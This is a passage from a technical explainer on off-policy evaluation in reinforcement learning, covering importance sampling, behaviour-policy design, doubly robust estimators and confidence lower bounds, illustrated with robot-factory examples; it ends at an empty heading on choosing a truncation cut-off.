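A single run now gives the exact answer. The probabilities don't have to be perfect. If the evaluator tosses a coin to choose between A and B, the weighted returns are 1.98 and 2.00, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Behaviour Policy Optimization*, illustrate the idea by estimating the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 4. This happens about once in 32,000 draws, so drawing from a wider distribution and reweighting is much more efficient. They use the method to train policies, and in practice they cap the weights, which introduces a little bias that an evaluator who needs an unbiased estimate can't accept.

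The formula requires J and the returns, which the evaluator doesn't know. Zero variance also depends on two assumptions that Hanna and colleagues call restrictive. One is that all the returns are positive, since a probability can't be negative. If the signs are mixed, the best choice is to sample in proportion to the absolute value of the return. If B returned −100, the weighted returns would be +1.99 or −1.99, and the standard deviation would drop from about 10 to 2 but not to zero.

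The environment must also be deterministic, because the behaviour policy controls only the actions. If one part in 100 is defective and jams the line whatever the robot does, choosing different actions won't reduce the noise this adds to the estimate.

### Searching by gradient descent

Hanna and colleagues start from the target policy and improve it step by step. For an unbiased estimate, the mean squared error of one weighted return is E[(weighted return)²] − J². Changing the behaviour policy affects only the first term. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, the gradient of the error is

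−E[(weighted return)² × Σₜ ∂ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) / ∂θ]

where π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the action taken at step t. The evaluator can estimate this from sampled trajectories without knowing how the environment works. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Set the behaviour policy equal to the target policy.
2. Run a batch of trajectories with the current behaviour policy.
3. Compute the weighted return of each trajectory.
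4. Adjust θ to make the actions in each trajectory more likely, in proportion to the square of its weighted return.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end average the weighted returns from all batches.

In the two-action example, A starts with a squared weighted return of 1 and B with 10,000. When B finally occurs, the algorithm makes it much more likely. This reduces B's weight, and the process settles where both actions have the same weighted return. The early batches can still be used in the estimate because the algorithm fixes each batch's policy before the batch begins, which makes every weighted return an unbiased estimate of J.

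Hanna and colleagues first tested the search in a 4 × 4 gridworld with two target policies, one from early in training and one from the end. After the search, they collected 100 new trajectories with the final behaviour policy. The mean squared error was lower than with 100 trajectories from the target policy, by 85% for the early policy and 31% for the finished one. Achieving the same error with the target policy would take almost seven times as many trajectories for the early policy and about one and a half times as many for the finished one. The early policy's returns varied much more, so there was more variance to remove.

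The search helped a lot in one simulated control task, swinging up a pole on a cart, but only a little in the other, swinging up a two-link arm. In a further gridworld test, Hanna and colleagues varied how often the target policy took an action that ended the trajectory with a reward of 50. The relative drop in variance was largest when the target policy rarely took that action.

The method's weak point is the size of the adjustment in step 4. With large steps the search diverged, and with very small ones it takes many batches to improve. Chen and colleagues note that the step sizes in the original experiments differed by a factor of up to 100,000 between environments. Tuning the step size on the real system would use up the runs that the method is meant to save.

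### Learning from old logs where to look

Liu and colleagues avoid the search by computing a good behaviour policy directly from old logs. In each state, the probability of an action is proportional to

target probability × √(average squared return after that action)

This is the best choice for the current step if the target policy takes over afterwards. Finding the policy that is best over all steps at once would require a model of the environment.

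The average squared return looks hard to learn, but there is a shortcut. Write the return as G = r + G′, where r is the immediate reward and G′ is everything after it. Then G² = r² + 2rG′ + G′². The average of G′ is q − r, where q is the ordinary action value, so

average of G² = 2rq − r² + average of G′²

This equation has the same form as the one for ordinary values, with 2rq − r² in place of the reward. An evaluator can therefore run fitted Q-evaluation twice, first to learn q and then to learn the squared returns. This works even if the log is an unordered mix of single steps from unknown policies.

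Fitted Q-evaluation is biased, but here it is used only to choose where to collect data. The estimate of J comes from new trajectories with known action probabilities, so it stays unbiased however poor the learned values are, as long as the data-collection policy covers the target policy's actions. Moderate errors in those values also add little variance, because the bound on the added variance grows with the square of the relative error, and halving the error cuts the bound to about a quarter.

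In a gridworld with 27,000 states, the method needed 540 steps to match the accuracy that the target policy reached in 1,200. With more logged data it needed 420, while gradient search needed 990. In five robot simulations in the MuJoCo physics engine, the method saved between 19% and 65% of the trajectories. Gradient search saved 5% to 11% in four of them and did slightly worse than the target policy in the fifth, far from the 85% reduction in the small gridworld.

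Liu, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Doubly Optimal Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, add a control variate and choose the behaviour policy to suit it. They subtract the learned value of the action taken from each return, then add back that value's average under the target policy, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the learned values are wrong. If the values are exact, the only noise left comes from the environment. In gridworlds, the variance was about 0.28 times that of the target policy, compared with 0.47 to 0.48 for the better behaviour policy alone. The table shows what each part contributes in MuJoCo, measured by the number of trajectories needed to match 1,000 runs of the target policy.

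| Task | Behaviour policy only | Control variate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 810 | 636 | 492 |
| Hopper | 544 | 582 | 372 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 727 | 651 | 426 |
| Inverted pendulum | 356 | 439 | 225 |
| Walker | 705 | 658 | 475 |

The control variate alone beats the behaviour policy alone in three of the five tasks, which matters for anyone who can't choose how the data are collected. With very little logged data, the learned quantities may be inaccurate, so Liu and colleagues recommend running the target policy instead.

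A factory with several candidate policies can use the same runs to evaluate all of them. In *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025) design one behaviour policy that gives an unbiased estimate for every candidate. If the candidates are similar enough, n shared runs are at least as informative about each candidate as n runs of that candidate alone. The candidate that scores best still needs to be tested on new runs.

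### If the simulator is wrong

An evaluator can also search for the behaviour policy in a simulator, which requires no real trials. An inaccurate simulator doesn't bias the result, because the importance weight depends only on the action probabilities, which the evaluator knows exactly. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's, and the environment's part cancels because it is the same in the weight's numerator and denominator. If the evaluator instead uses a simulator to predict J directly, the simulator's errors carry over into the estimate.

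A wrong simulator increases the variance, sometimes by a lot. In the two-action example, suppose the simulator gives B a return of 0.1 when the real return is 100. Under the formula, B is then picked only about once in 1,000 runs, and the standard deviation rises from 9.9 to 31. The estimate is still unbiased, but the normal approximation fails as it did with the jams, because B never occurs in 90% of datasets with 100 runs. In those datasets the interval shrinks to a point at 0.99, half the true value. The evaluator needs a bound that allows for the largest possible weighted return, which here is about 990.

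A simple safeguard is what statisticians call a defensive mixture. Before each trajectory, the evaluator tosses a fair coin to decide whether to run the target policy or the new behaviour policy, and computes the weights for the mixture, so no weight can exceed 2. This reduces the standard deviation from 31 to 13 with the misleading simulator. The standard deviation rises from zero to 1.1 with a perfect simulator, but is still far below 9.9.

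Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, account for possible simulator errors when searching for a behaviour policy. An inner loop alters the simulated environment to maximise the variance, with an optional penalty for moving too far from the original. An outer loop then adjusts the behaviour policy to reduce that worst-case variance. For a simple class of policies, they prove that the result approaches the lowest possible worst-case variance at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of outer steps.

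The tests covered three randomly generated problems, the largest with 30 states and 15 actions, and an inventory problem, with 900 runs per result. Each method was tested in the altered environment where it performed worst. Variance rose more for gradient search and one other earlier method than for simply running the target policy, and it rose least for the robust method. The problems are small, so the results are better evidence that the earlier methods are vulnerable to such changes than of how well the robust method would work on a real robot.

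### When informative events are dangerous

The search makes high-magnitude returns more frequent, whether they are positive or negative. Suppose the factory's jams come from an action that the new policy takes on 1% of attempts, with a return of −49, while every other action has a return of 1. The lowest-variance behaviour policy takes the jamming action on 33% of attempts. Each attempt is more informative, so the factory needs about a thirteenth as many for the same accuracy. But each attempt is also 33 times as likely to jam the line, so the evaluation causes about 2.6 times as many jams. This trade-off would be worthwhile in a simulator, but it could be unacceptable on a real production line, and especially with patients.

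Chen and colleagues (2024) add a limit on cost, which they record separately from reward. At every state, the behaviour policy's expected future cost may be at most 1 + ε times that of the target policy. The target policy always satisfies this limit, so the lowest-variance policy within it has at most the target policy's variance. With ε = 0, the average cost of collecting the data should be no higher than that of running the target policy.

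In gridworlds, a trajectory under the constrained method cost about 0.85 times as much as one under the target policy, compared with 1.6 times for the unconstrained method of Liu and colleagues. In MuJoCo, the constrained method matched the target policy's accuracy at 25% to 58% lower total cost. The unconstrained method needed fewer trajectories than the target policy, but its total cost was higher in three of the five tasks.

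Collecting data under the constraint can't reduce variance when the costly event is the main source of that variance. In the jamming example with ε = 0, the behaviour policy may not jam the line more often than the target policy does, so it can do no better than copy the target policy. The method helps when the informative actions differ from the costly ones. The evaluator also has to estimate the costs from old logs, so the limit is only as reliable as those estimates. Because the limit is relative to the target policy, it gives no protection if that policy is too dangerous to run. The evaluator then has to use trajectories that a safer policy has already produced.

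## Unbiased estimates from logged data, and how their variance grows

Importance sampling lets an evaluator estimate a new policy's expected return from trajectories that a safer policy has already produced. The estimate is unbiased under conditions that a factory can often meet, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps in a trajectory. In a 20-step task with two ordinary policies, 100,000 logged trajectories can give an estimate only about as precise as one from five runs of the new policy.

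### Deriving the weight

Write G(τ) for the return of a trajectory τ. The expected return is a sum over every trajectory that could occur:

J = Σ P_target(τ) × G(τ)

The trajectories in the log occurred with other probabilities, P_behaviour(τ). Multiply and divide each term by them:

J = Σ P_behaviour(τ) × [P_target(τ) / P_behaviour(τ)] × G(τ)

This is now an average over trajectories from the behaviour policy, which are the ones the evaluator has. Only the ratio in brackets is missing. The probability of a trajectory under a policy π is a product:

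P(τ) = p(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

The unknown factors written p belong to the environment and cancel, which leaves the importance weight:

w(τ) = product over all steps of π_target(aₜ | sₜ) / π_behaviour(aₜ | sₜ)

*Ordinary importance sampling* averages w × G over the logged trajectories. The proof that it is unbiased takes two lines:

E[w × G] = Σ P_behaviour(τ) × [P_target(τ) / P_behaviour(τ)] × G(τ)

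= Σ P_target(τ) × G(τ) = J

The step from the first line to the second fails if the target policy can produce a trajectory that the behaviour policy cannot, so the log has to cover the target policy's actions. Setting G to 1 shows that the weights have an expected value of 1.

Suppose the factory randomised its old controller, so that at each step the robot made a fast or a slow motion with equal probability. The new policy chooses the fast motion with probability 0.9. A fast step then multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and a slow step by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. In one logged attempt, the robot made two fast motions and then a slow one, and placed the part, for a return of 1. The attempt's weight is 1.8 × 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.648, so it enters the average as 0.648. A successful attempt with three fast steps enters as 5.832. Individual contributions can exceed 1 even though a success rate cannot, and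 only their average is meaningful.

### The cost of a long horizon

The variance of one weighted return is E[w²G²] − J², so the size of the squared weights matters. For a single step of the example, the mean squared weight is

0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64

The old controller chose each motion independently, so the mean squared weight after H steps is the product of the per-step means, or 1.64^H.

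The usual way to express the damage is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted trajectories that would be about as informative as the weighted ones:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size is n when all n weights are equal, and about 1 when one weight is far larger than all the others. Because the weights average 1, the effective sample size for a very large log is close to n divided by the mean squared weight.

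| Steps | Mean squared weight | Largest possible weight | 100,000 trajectories are worth about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.8 | 61,000 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 18.9 | 8,400 |
| 10 | 141 | 357 | 710 |
| 20 | 19,800 | 127,000 | 5 |
| 30 | 2.8 million | 46 million | 0.04 |

In the last row, the whole log is less informative than one run of the new policy. The mean squared weight grows much more slowly when the two policies are more alike. If the new policy chose the fast motion with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, the mean squared weight would be 1.04 per step and only 2.2 after 20 steps, and the 100,000 trajectories would be as informative as about 46,000 runs of the new policy.

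An evaluator can do this calculation before collecting any data when the action probabilities don't depend on the state, as here. Otherwise, they can estimate the result roughly from a small pilot log.

### Usually too low, occasionally far too high

Variance alone doesn't convey how strange these estimates are. To isolate the effect of the weights, suppose that every 20-step trajectory has a return of 1, so J = 1. (*Weighted importance sampling*, which divides by the sum of the weights, would get this case exactly right, but it is biased in general.)

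A typical logged trajectory has ten fast steps and ten slow ones, and its weight is about 0.00004. Only 2% of trajectories have a weight above 1. A trajectory with 20 fast steps has a weight of 127,000 but occurs only about once in a million trajectories. With 1,000 trajectories, the median estimate is about a third of the true value, and roughly four datasets in five give an estimate that is too low. In about one dataset in 1,000, a single all-fast trajectory pushes the estimate above 127. The estimator is unbiased because these rare, very large estimates offset the many low ones.

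Even with a hundred times as much data (100,000 trajectories), about two thirds of datasets give an estimate below 1, and 9% contain an all-fast trajectory, which alone adds 1.27 to the estimate.

*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that this pattern is general. Under fairly mild conditions, if the two policies differ, the weighted return of a trajectory converges to zero with probability 1 as the horizon grows, although its average stays J. The paper also proves that the variance grows at least exponentially once the horizon is long enough.

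The sign of the returns affects which deployment mistake is more likely. If returns are positive, the estimate is usually too low, which mostly leads to rejecting good policies. If returns are negative, for example because each step carries a penalty, an estimate that is too close to zero is too high, so the usual error makes the new policy look better than it is. Adding a constant that changes the sign of every return, then subtracting it from the final estimate, reverses the direction of the usual error. The estimate stays unbiased because the expected weight is 1.

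The effective sample size can be misleading too, because the evaluator computes it from the observed weights. In the 20-step example with 100,000 trajectories, the formula typically returns about 18 instead of the true value of 5, because the heaviest possible trajectory is usually missing from the data. With 1,000 trajectories the true value is 0.05, but the formula can never return less than 1. A low computed value is therefore good evidence that the estimate is unreliable, but a moderate value is weaker evidence that it is reliable. In the sedative study by Lee and colleagues, the 3.33 effective admissions may well have been an overestimate.

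### Weighting each reward separately

Ordinary importance sampling multiplies every reward by the weight of the whole trajectory, including actions that came after the reward. Those later actions can't have influenced it. Their ratios average 1 whatever happened before, so they add noise and correct nothing. *Per-decision importance sampling* leaves them out:

estimate from one trajectory = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

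where wₜ is the product of the ratios up to and including step t. This is also unbiased. In the logged attempt with fast, fast, slow, suppose the part landed in the tray at the second step. The per-decision weight is 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24, and the slow third step no longer matters.

How much this reduces the variance depends on when rewards arrive. If the return of 1 in the 20-step example comes in equal instalments of 0.05 per step, the variance of one trajectory's estimate falls from about 19,800 to 520, and the standard error with 100,000 trajectories falls from 0.45 to 0.07. The variance still grows exponentially with the number of steps, because the late rewards are still multiplied by the full weight. If the whole reward comes at the last step, as it does when a patient's outcome is only known at discharge, the two methods give the same estimate.

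Dropping unnecessary factors can increase the variance. Suppose every trajectory has two steps with a reward of 1 and then −1. The return is always 0, so ordinary importance sampling gives exactly 0 every time. The per-decision estimate is w₁ − w₂, which is 0 only on average, because the rewards are weighted separately and no longer cancel. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill found that the variance can increase even when no reward is negative. In one of their two-step problems, it is 0.12 for ordinary importance sampling and 0.2448 for the per-decision version. They prove that the per-decision version is no worse when the weights and the weighted rewards are positively correlated, which they expect to be the case if the target policy is close to optimal.

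### Adding a model without adding its bias

Evaluators often have a model, such as action values from fitted Q-evaluation. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) uses such a model as a control variate, extending a method for one-step decisions to whole trajectories.

Let Q̂(s, a) be the model's guess at the return from taking action a in state s and following the target policy afterwards. Let V̂(s) be the average of Q̂(s, a) over the target policy's actions, and ρₜ the probability ratio for step t alone. The *doubly robust* estimate works backwards from the end of the trajectory, starting with D = 0 after the last step:

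Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ × (rₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

D₁ is the estimate from that trajectory, and the evaluator averages D₁ over the logged trajectories. Each estimate starts from the model's prediction and corrects it by the weighted difference between what happened and what the model predicted.

To see why errors in the model cause no bias, average the term ρ × Q̂ over the behaviour policy's actions:

Σ π_behaviour(a | s) × [π_target(a | s) / π_behaviour(a | s)] × Q̂(s, a) = V̂(s)

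The formula adds V̂ and subtracts a term that averages V̂. The two cancel whatever numbers the model contains, and the per-decision estimate is what remains. (A model that predicts 0 everywhere gives the per-decision estimate exactly.)

The effect on variance is easiest to see with one step. If the fast motion succeeds 80% of the time and the slow one 50%, the new policy's success rate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77.

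| Model's predictions (fast, slow) | Model's own estimate of J | Doubly robust average | Standard deviation per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 (no model) | 0 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 0.8, 0.5 (correct) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 0.3, 0.9 (wrong order) | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 1.8, 0.5 (bad extrapolation) | 1.67 | 0.77 | 1.04 |

The third model ranks the two motions in the wrong order but still reduces the noise, because using no model amounts to predicting 0, which is a worse guess for a motion that succeeds 80% of the time. The fourth model predicts an impossible 1.8 successes per attempt, as a regression can when it has little data, and makes the estimate noisier than using no model. The noise depends on the model's error multiplied by the ratio ρ, so errors matter most for actions that the target policy takes much more often than the behaviour policy does.

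Kallus and Uehara (2019) warn in *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that a doubly robust estimate with a badly specified model can be worse than both ordinary and weighted importance sampling. They propose alternatives designed to be more efficient than all three. An evaluator can also compare the spread of the estimates with and without the model on a pilot sample, and drop the model if it doesn't reduce the spread.

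### Conditions for staying unbiased

The cancellation only works if the evaluator knows the behaviour policy's probabilities. Suppose the evaluator believes the old controller chose the fast motion 60% of the time, but it actually did so 50% of the time. Without a model, the estimate averages 0.66 instead of 0.77. With the wrong-order model it averages 0.69, and with the correct model 0.77. The method is called "doubly robust" because, as data grow, the bias disappears if either the probabilities or the model is right. If both are somewhat wrong, some bias remains.

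The model also has to be fitted on data other than the trajectories used to correct it. If a very flexible model fits the reward of every logged attempt exactly, r − Q̂ is zero for all of them, so the correction vanishes and the doubly robust estimate is just the model's prediction. Less flexible models cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

Setting data aside for the model is wasteful, so Jiang and Li split the log into parts. They fit a model on all parts but one, use it to correct the estimate from the part left out, repeat this for each part, and average the results. Each part's estimate is unbiased, so the average is too, and every trajectory is used both to fit models and to estimate the new policy's value. The new policy must also be independent of these trajectories, but it can share its training data with the model, so an engineer can fit Q̂ to that dataset without setting aside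 any of the log.

### How well it worked in Jiang and Li's experiments

Jiang and Li's first test was mountain car, a standard toy problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They limited trajectories to 100 steps, and the behaviour policy chose among three actions at random. They trained a policy on 2,000 trajectories, then mixed in the behaviour policy at four proportions, from zero to three quarters, to make the evaluation progressively easier. They evaluated each blend on 5,000 trajectories and repeated the evaluation over 4,000 times.

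With the best split of the data between fitting the model and computing the estimate, the doubly robust method had a lower error for all four blends than per-decision or weighted importance sampling using all the data. Even with a constant guess instead of a fitted model, it had a lower error than both most of the time. Every step in mountain car gives a reward of −1, so a guess of zero is far from the truth and almost any sensible constant is better.

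Results were more mixed in a sailing problem on a 10 × 10 grid, with eight directions of travel and 2,500 evaluation trajectories. Weighted importance sampling did as well as the doubly robust method for two of the four blends. For a third, the doubly robust method beat all the other methods by a wide margin, including the model's prediction.

In these comparisons, some estimates fell far outside the range of possible returns. Jiang and Li cropped them to that range because they would otherwise have needed far more simulations for stable results. Such extreme estimates are unsurprising, since a mountain-car trajectory that runs for all 100 steps can have a weight of 3 to the power 100, a 48-digit number, when the target policy is the unblended one. Because of the cropping, the published errors leave out the worst of the skew, and the estimates behind them are not strictly unbiased.

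For a third test, Jiang and Li built a simulator from records of a charity's mailings, with 3,754 trajectories of 22 steps and 12 possible actions. They used a variant that also removes noise from the environment's transitions by assuming the model's transition probabilities are correct. It had the lowest error at every blend, but the model's transitions had the same form as the simulator's, so that assumption was almost true by construction. The variant is slightly biased when the transitions are wrong, and the guaranteed limit on the bias is loose. If the model's transition probabilities for some state and action are off by a total of 0.01, values are at most 1 and there are 20 undiscounted steps, the limit is 0.20.

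The experiment closest to a deployment decision used mountain car again. An algorithm generated candidate policies from part of the data, computed a lower bound for each from the rest, and recommended the one with the highest bound, or kept the old policy if no bound was better. The algorithm found much better policies with doubly robust estimates than with importance sampling, because with importance sampling it could hardly ever recommend a policy very different from the old one. Jiang and Li then trained the candidates to be as bad as possible, to test whether the doubly robust version was merely less cautious. With 5,000 trajectories, it was at least as safe as the importance sampling version at the same confidence setting.

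That is encouraging, but it is not a guarantee. The bounds relied on the normal approximation, and the algorithm picked the highest of up to 40 of them without testing its choice on fresh trajectories.

### What no unbiased estimator can avoid

Doubly robust estimates are noisy even with a perfect model. Suppose a 20-step attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 whatever the robot does, and the outcome is decided at the last step. The correct model then predicts 0.8 at every step, and the estimate from one trajectory is 0.8 plus the full importance weight times the difference between the outcome and 0.8. With 100,000 trajectories, the standard error is 0.18, compared with 0.40 for ordinary importance sampling. Running the new policy five times would also give a standard error of 0.18.

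Jiang and Li show that this remainder is unavoidable unless the evaluator assumes more about the environment. They consider problems with finitely many actions and observations in which the future may depend on the entire past. For these, the variance of any unbiased estimator is at least

Σ E[wₜ₋₁² × variance of V(sₜ) given everything before step t]

where V is the true value, and the sum runs over all steps and the final outcome. The doubly robust estimate with a perfect model has exactly this variance. The squared weights are still in the formula, so whenever chance matters late in a trajectory, the cost can be exponential for every unbiased method.

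*Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) derives a lower limit on the large-sample mean squared error of any "regular" estimator, biased or unbiased. A regular estimator is roughly one whose accuracy doesn't change abruptly when the environment changes by an undetectable amount. If the future may depend on the entire past, the limit generally grows exponentially with the horizon. If the problem is *Markov*, meaning the current state contains everything in the past that matters for the future, the limit grows at most with the square of the horizon, provided the two policies visit sufficiently similar states and actions.

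The reduction in data therefore comes from the Markov assumption. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) illustrates this with a problem that has one state and two actions. A modest log, with each action tried many times, is enough to evaluate any policy. Importance sampling still needs exponentially many trajectories because it treats each sequence of actions as a separate case and ignores that they all pass through the same state.

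The 20-step example with instalments of 0.05 can serve as such a problem. The evaluator can weight each reward by the probability that the target policy is in that state and takes that action at that step, divided by the same probability under the behaviour policy, instead of multiplying ratios along the trajectory. With one state, this weight is 1.8 or 0.2 at every step. The variance of one trajectory's estimate is 0.032, compared with 520 for the per-decision version.

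In real problems, the evaluator has to estimate from the log how often the target policy would visit each state, which generally brings back some bias. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill also show that in some short problems, state-based weights do worse than ordinary importance sampling even when the weights are exactly right. For long horizons, though, the difference between exponential and quadratic growth in variance usually matters far more. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) shows that many existing importance-sampling and doubly robust methods also waste information when the environment follows the same rules at every step.

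Jiang and Xie state the limit for plain importance sampling in a form that is useful for planning. If no single-step ratio exceeds C and returns lie between 0 and V_max, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most a constant times

V_max × √(C^H × ln(1/δ) / n)

To keep C^H moderate over H steps, C can exceed 1 only by an amount proportional to 1/H, which restricts the method to target policies very close to the behaviour policy. Jiang and Xie add that weighted and doubly robust versions have a similar limitation. They also caution against treating C^H as a constant, as statisticians do when they let n grow and hold everything else fixed, because C^H may exceed the size of any dataset.

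### If the state leaves something out

Jiang and Li argue that every assumption an evaluator makes lowers the credibility of the result, and the Markov assumption is a strong one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the Markov assumption routinely fails in applied settings. Importance sampling doesn't need it if the evaluator knows the probability of each logged action given the information the behaviour policy used to choose it.

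Data can sometimes reveal that the Markov assumption fails. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) describes tests on eight weeks of hourly records of blood glucose, food, exercise and insulin from six people with type 1 diabetes. Two tests rejected the assumption that the latest one, two or three hours contain everything relevant, but neither rejected it for four hours. An evaluator could therefore reasonably define the state as the last four hours of data, though failing to reject an assumption with six patients is not strong evidence for it. However, as Kallus and Uehara point out, if the state is extended to include the whole history, the limit for Markov problems becomes the exponential one again.

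*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) proves that evaluation can be exponentially hard when part of the state is hidden. In its example, a robot's first move puts it in one of two corridors that look identical to it. A reward at the end is more likely in one corridor than in the other. At each step the robot can continue or go through a gate that places it in a known corridor. The target policy always continues, so its expected return is 0.25 or 0.75, depending on which corridor the first move leads to. The evaluator knows everything about the environment except which corridor that is.

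The behaviour policy takes every action with probability at least 1/6, and the log contains many visits to both corridors. But a trajectory that passes through a gate gives no information about the first move, and in the 24-step version only about one in 22,000 avoids all the gates. The best possible estimator, biased or not, needs 43 logged trajectories to have a 90% chance of distinguishing 0.25 from 0.75 when there are 4 steps, and 143,982 when there are 24. If the evaluator can run the target policy itself, seven trajectories are enough at any length.

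## Computing a lower bound from unbiased estimates

The deployment rule requires a lower confidence bound, so the evaluator must turn n unbiased estimates, from supervised runs or logged trajectories, into one number that is unlikely to exceed J. A *concentration inequality* bounds the probability that an average exceeds its expected value by more than a given amount. It holds at every sample size and doesn't assume that the errors are normal.

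### Where the proof uses unbiasedness

Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963, applies to independent estimates X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ that lie between 0 and 1. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, trace it to a fact that Hoeffding proved about any such estimate with mean J. For every number λ,

E[exp(λ(X − J) − λ²/8)] ≤ 1

Let M be the product of the n terms inside the brackets, one for each estimate. Because the estimates are independent, the average of M is also at most 1. M is never negative, so it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Otherwise those cases alone would push its average above 1. (This step is Markov's inequality.) For a positive λ, taking logarithms shows that M reaches 1/δ exactly when the average estimate X̄ satisfies

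X̄ − J ≥ ln(1/δ)/(λn) + λ/8

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(8 ln(1/δ)/n). With that choice, the lower bound is

L = X̄ − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The first line of the proof relies on unbiasedness. If the estimates have mean m instead of J, the same steps produce a lower bound on m. This is still a valid lower bound on J if m is below J, so the proof holds under downward bias but not upward bias.

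### An easy case

Suppose the factory grades each attempt between 0 and 1 for speed and placement. In 1,000 supervised runs, the new policy averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.2. At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's bound is 0.80 − 0.039 = 0.761.

Hoeffding's bound ignores the standard deviation and allows for the worst case, which is 0.5 for numbers between 0 and 1. Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published an *empirical Bernstein* bound in 2009 that uses the sample variance V. For estimates between 0 and b, it is

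L = X̄ − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7b ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

In the factory, that is 0.80 − 0.017 − 0.009 = 0.774.

| Bound | Result | What it uses | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.761 | Average and range | Independent runs, known range |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.774 | Average, variance and range | Independent runs, known range |
| Normal approximation | 0.790 | Average and variance | Independent runs, average close to normal |

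The empirical Bernstein bound's guarantee requires more data. Even in a very large sample, where the bound's last term is negligible, the bound lies 2.72 standard errors below the average, compared with 1.645 for the normal approximation, so matching the normal bound takes about 2.7 times as many runs.

Anderson's 1969 bound needs no upper limit on the estimates. To compute it, one draws a band around the observed distribution and finds the lowest mean of any distribution inside the band. This amounts to replacing the largest observations with the smallest possible value. The share to replace is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), or 4.3% of 1,000 runs. If those runs all scored close to 1, the bound is about 0.757, slightly worse than Hoeffding's. As Thomas points out, the bound also requires every observation to have the same distribution, so it can't be used on a log from several behaviour policies.

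### The same bounds on a log

The gaps between these bounds are much larger for weighted returns. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) tested the bounds on a simplified mountain-car problem with 20 steps. They scaled returns to lie between 0 and 1, collected 100,000 trajectories with a mediocre behaviour policy, and adjusted that policy along a policy gradient to get the target policy. The weighted returns averaged 0.191. The largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion, because the probability ratio could be almost 3 at every step.

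| Method | 95% lower bound on J |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues' truncation | 0.154 |

(The two negative bounds fit a largest possible weighted return of about 1.5 billion, a little less than the stated limit.)

A return between 0 and 1 can't have a negative mean, so the negative bounds are valid but useless. Hoeffding's bound subtracts an amount proportional to b/√n. The corresponding term in the empirical Bernstein bound is proportional to b/n, which shrinks faster as n grows but is still enormous here. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 130 billion trajectories, and reducing Hoeffding's to 0.1 would take more than 10^20.

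Anderson's bound depends on the largest value in the log, 316, not the largest possible one. With 100,000 trajectories, it sets the 429 largest values (0.43%) to zero. This lowers the average from 0.191 to 0.055, so those 429 trajectories must have supplied about 71% of the estimate.

### Cutting off the upper tail

Thomas and colleagues replace every weighted return above a cut-off c with c itself:

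Y = min(X, c)

Suppose four weighted returns are 0, 0.2, 1 and 30. Their average is 7.8. With a cut-off of 5, the last becomes 5 and the average drops to 1.55. No value ever goes up, so the expected value of Y is at most that of X, which is J. Any lower bound on the mean of Y is therefore also a lower bound on J. Because Y lies between 0 and c, the evaluator can apply the empirical Bernstein bound with c in place of b:

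L = Ȳ − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

where Ȳ and V are the average and variance of the truncated returns.

The cut-off deliberately biases the estimate downward, which is the safe direction for a lower bound, and makes the range much smaller. A very low cut-off discards most of the estimate, and a very high one leaves the range too large. In the mountain-car log, the best cut-off was around 100, which reduced the last term of the formula from 129,703 to about 0.009.

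The proof requires only that each weighted return have a mean of at most J. The bound therefore still holds if the behaviour policy never takes some action that the target policy uses, because with non-negative returns this gap in the log can only lower the estimate. The returns must be non-negative, however. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that if rewards can be negative, the evaluator must first shift and rescale the returns using a known lower limit. Doubly robust estimates are harder to handle, because subtracting the model's prediction can push a single trajectory's estimate far below zero even when every return is positive.

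Truncation can't make up for missing information. In the factory's 20-step log from the previous section, every return was 1, so J = 1, and the largest possible weight was 127,000. Hoeffding's lower bound from 100,000 trajectories is about −492. With a cut-off of 1,000, which is close to the best choice, the truncated weights average about 0.52 and the lower bound is typically about 0.31. This is much better than −492, but a test based on it would still reject almost any good policy.

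### Choosing the cut-off

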